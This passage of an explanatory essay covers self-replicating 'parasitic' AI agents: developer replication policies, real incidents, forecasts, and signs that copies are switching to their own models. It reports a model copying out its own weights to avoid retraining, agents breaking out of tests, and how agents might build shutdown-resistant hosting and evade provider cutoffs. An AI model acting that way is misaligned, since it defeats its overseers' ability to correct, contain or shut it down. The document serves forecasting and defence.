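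Another participant replied that the warning has to be real, because people would have reason to discount it if they learned that somebody could have tried to stop the outbreak and chose not to. The first reader called this a good point but wasn't sure that the public was so rational. The reader added that defences that failed through ordinary incompetence would still be informative, because people would probably handle more powerful AI just as badly. But the reader accepted that deliberate neglect could backfire, and that a decent attempt at defence might produce a better result.

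The reply is also stronger than the original proposal because defenders who held back would lose the chance to practice and learn which measures work, and would give the lineage more time to produce copies with their own models. A real attempt to stop it that failed would still alarm people, and it would also show them what to fix.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that warnings can have some effect even without a disaster. Denar reports that OpenAI has since published a framework for monitoring, investigating and disclosing misbehavior by its models. Anthropic searched its own records and encouraged other laboratories to do the same. These changes do more to improve reporting than to prevent replication.

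### Replication in developers' safety policies

A test can give warning before any outbreak. Clark estimated that an experimental worm completed a full attack about 37% of the time. He found that rate concerning, but low enough for the experiment to be a useful test of future open-weight models. The test would be most useful before release, while the developer can still withhold the model.

Whether a worrying result changes anything depends on the developer's policy. Air and colleagues report that two leading companies have reduced the role of replication in theirs:

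| Policy | Treatment of autonomous replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, original version | Triggers a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 |
| The same policy, version 2.0 (2024) | A "checkpoint" that does not by itself require ASL-3 |
| The same policy, version 3.0 (2026) | No longer among the ASL-3 thresholds |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | A research category, which does not hold up a release |

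On this account, as of May 2026, neither company's policy required it to delay a model because the model could replicate. A company might have good reasons for such a change, for instance if its limits on hacking ability cover much of the same danger. But replication had become easier in the meantime, as the Palisade results show. There was also some evidence that a model might try to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In tests, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

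A stricter threshold for model weights would still miss an agent that copied only its text. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposed separate tests for that case. They would measure whether an agent can build hosting that is hard to shut down, or open and pay for an account on such a service if one exists. They would then check whether it can keep itself running there for about a week and make further copies. The essay also proposed finding out how often agents with different personalities would try any of this.

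The public would also need to see the results. In the comments on the essay, eggsyntax asked whether AISI was still running RepliBench, since there seemed to be no results after the third quarter of 2025. The former AISI member guessed that it was, but said AISI published such results irregularly.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

Neither form seems to have appeared in public reports of real attacks by mid-November 2026. According to 24 Chasa, Anthropic stressed in October that fully autonomous self-replicating AI did not yet exist. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, told Formosa Deportiva that "several breakout events over the past six months" had settled whether AI worms were plausible. In the best-known breakouts of that period, at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents got out of tests while running on their developers' models. These breakouts are evidence about hacking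 and escape, but nobody has reported that the agents set up models of their own.

The closest case comes from a November 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), investigators found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system could find and attack flaws in web applications without human involvement. It was connected to several leading models and several local ones, so at least one attacker had already combined borrowed models with models that people can run themselves. Nothing in the account suggests that the system copied itself.

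The discovery depended on the operator's mistake, and in other cases detection can take months. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that attackers had been using since at least August. Google's analysts say such tools currently give up stealth for speed, but they expect the tools to become harder to spot.

Cases of stolen model access give a better idea of how quickly defenders could cut off a parasitic AI. Help Net Security describes a botnet that made millions of model calls with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before someone revoked them. Some other victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst losses reached $1 million. If those losses also built up at $100,000 a day, the thieves had access for about ten days. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that underground shops resell stolen access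 for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Because replacement access is on sale, revoking a key within a day would interrupt a parasitic AI but not necessarily end it.

### Forecasts

Several people have estimated when self-spreading AI will appear or become dangerous, though they were not all predicting the same thing.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| eggsyntax, early 2026 | Serious harm from self-copying agents in 2026, not counting scams that people start | Below 20% |
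| A reader of the essay, early 2026 | Text-only replicators appear by the end of 2026 | 50% |
| A participant in the discussion of the Toronto worm | Such worms appear by the end of 2026 | 20% |
| The same participant | They appear in the wild by the end of 2027 | 80% |
| Anthropic's researchers, October 2026 | Small models become capable enough for a successful worm | By the end of 2026 |
| Chris Canal, October 2026 | The time he would be really worried | Summer 2027 |

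The lack of reported cases is consistent with all the low estimates for 2026, so it does little to show which of them is most accurate. It is some evidence against the even odds given by the reader. If half of all such outbreaks would have become public, a year without a report should lower a 50% estimate to 33%. The estimate should hardly change if nearly all of them would stay hidden.

The participant's two forecasts for worms imply that the chance of one rises sharply in 2027. If none appears by the end of 2026, the implied chance of one in the following year is 75% (0.60 ÷ 0.80). When making these forecasts, the participant misremembered the Toronto experiment as less advanced than it was, and later said the remaining gaps were probably easy to close. The participant still expected the worms to hit poorly secured networks and cause little more damage than conventional attacks.

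Anthropic's researchers are less sure that defenders could remove these replicators. The Hungarian article *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (444, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that people should make it harder for such replicators to spread, but also prepare for a world in which removing them is no longer possible.

### Signs that a lineage is switching

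If a parasitic AI did appear, defenders would want to know whether its copies were acquiring models of their own. The first evidence could be in a provider's records, because an agent that planned the move would probably use its borrowed model to work out how. Requests about which open-weight models fit on a particular GPU, or how to connect a harness to a local model, would be alarming from an account that the provider had already linked to a self-copying agent, though programmers routinely ask the same things. Instructions added to the agent's identity files for each copy to install a model when it finds a suitable machine would be even clearer evidence.

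The next signs would appear on the machines. A server that had been calling a model provider might download a very large file, start a model-serving program and then stop calling the provider. Its GPU memory would stay occupied even when its owner had no job running. Unrelated machines might download the same open-weight model from a hosting site soon after the agent reached them. If the agent paid for its own computing, its spending would shift from model access to GPU rental. Each of these events is common in legitimate AI work, so they would be much stronger evidence in combination, on machines that defenders already suspected were infected.

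The most direct test would be a provider cutting off the AI's access. If the provider disabled every account it had linked to the lineage and the same scams or break-in attempts continued, some copies would have found another source of model access. That source could be a second provider, a stranger's open model server or a model of their own. Ruling out a second provider would require providers to compare records, and investigators would have to examine a surviving copy to tell the other two apart.
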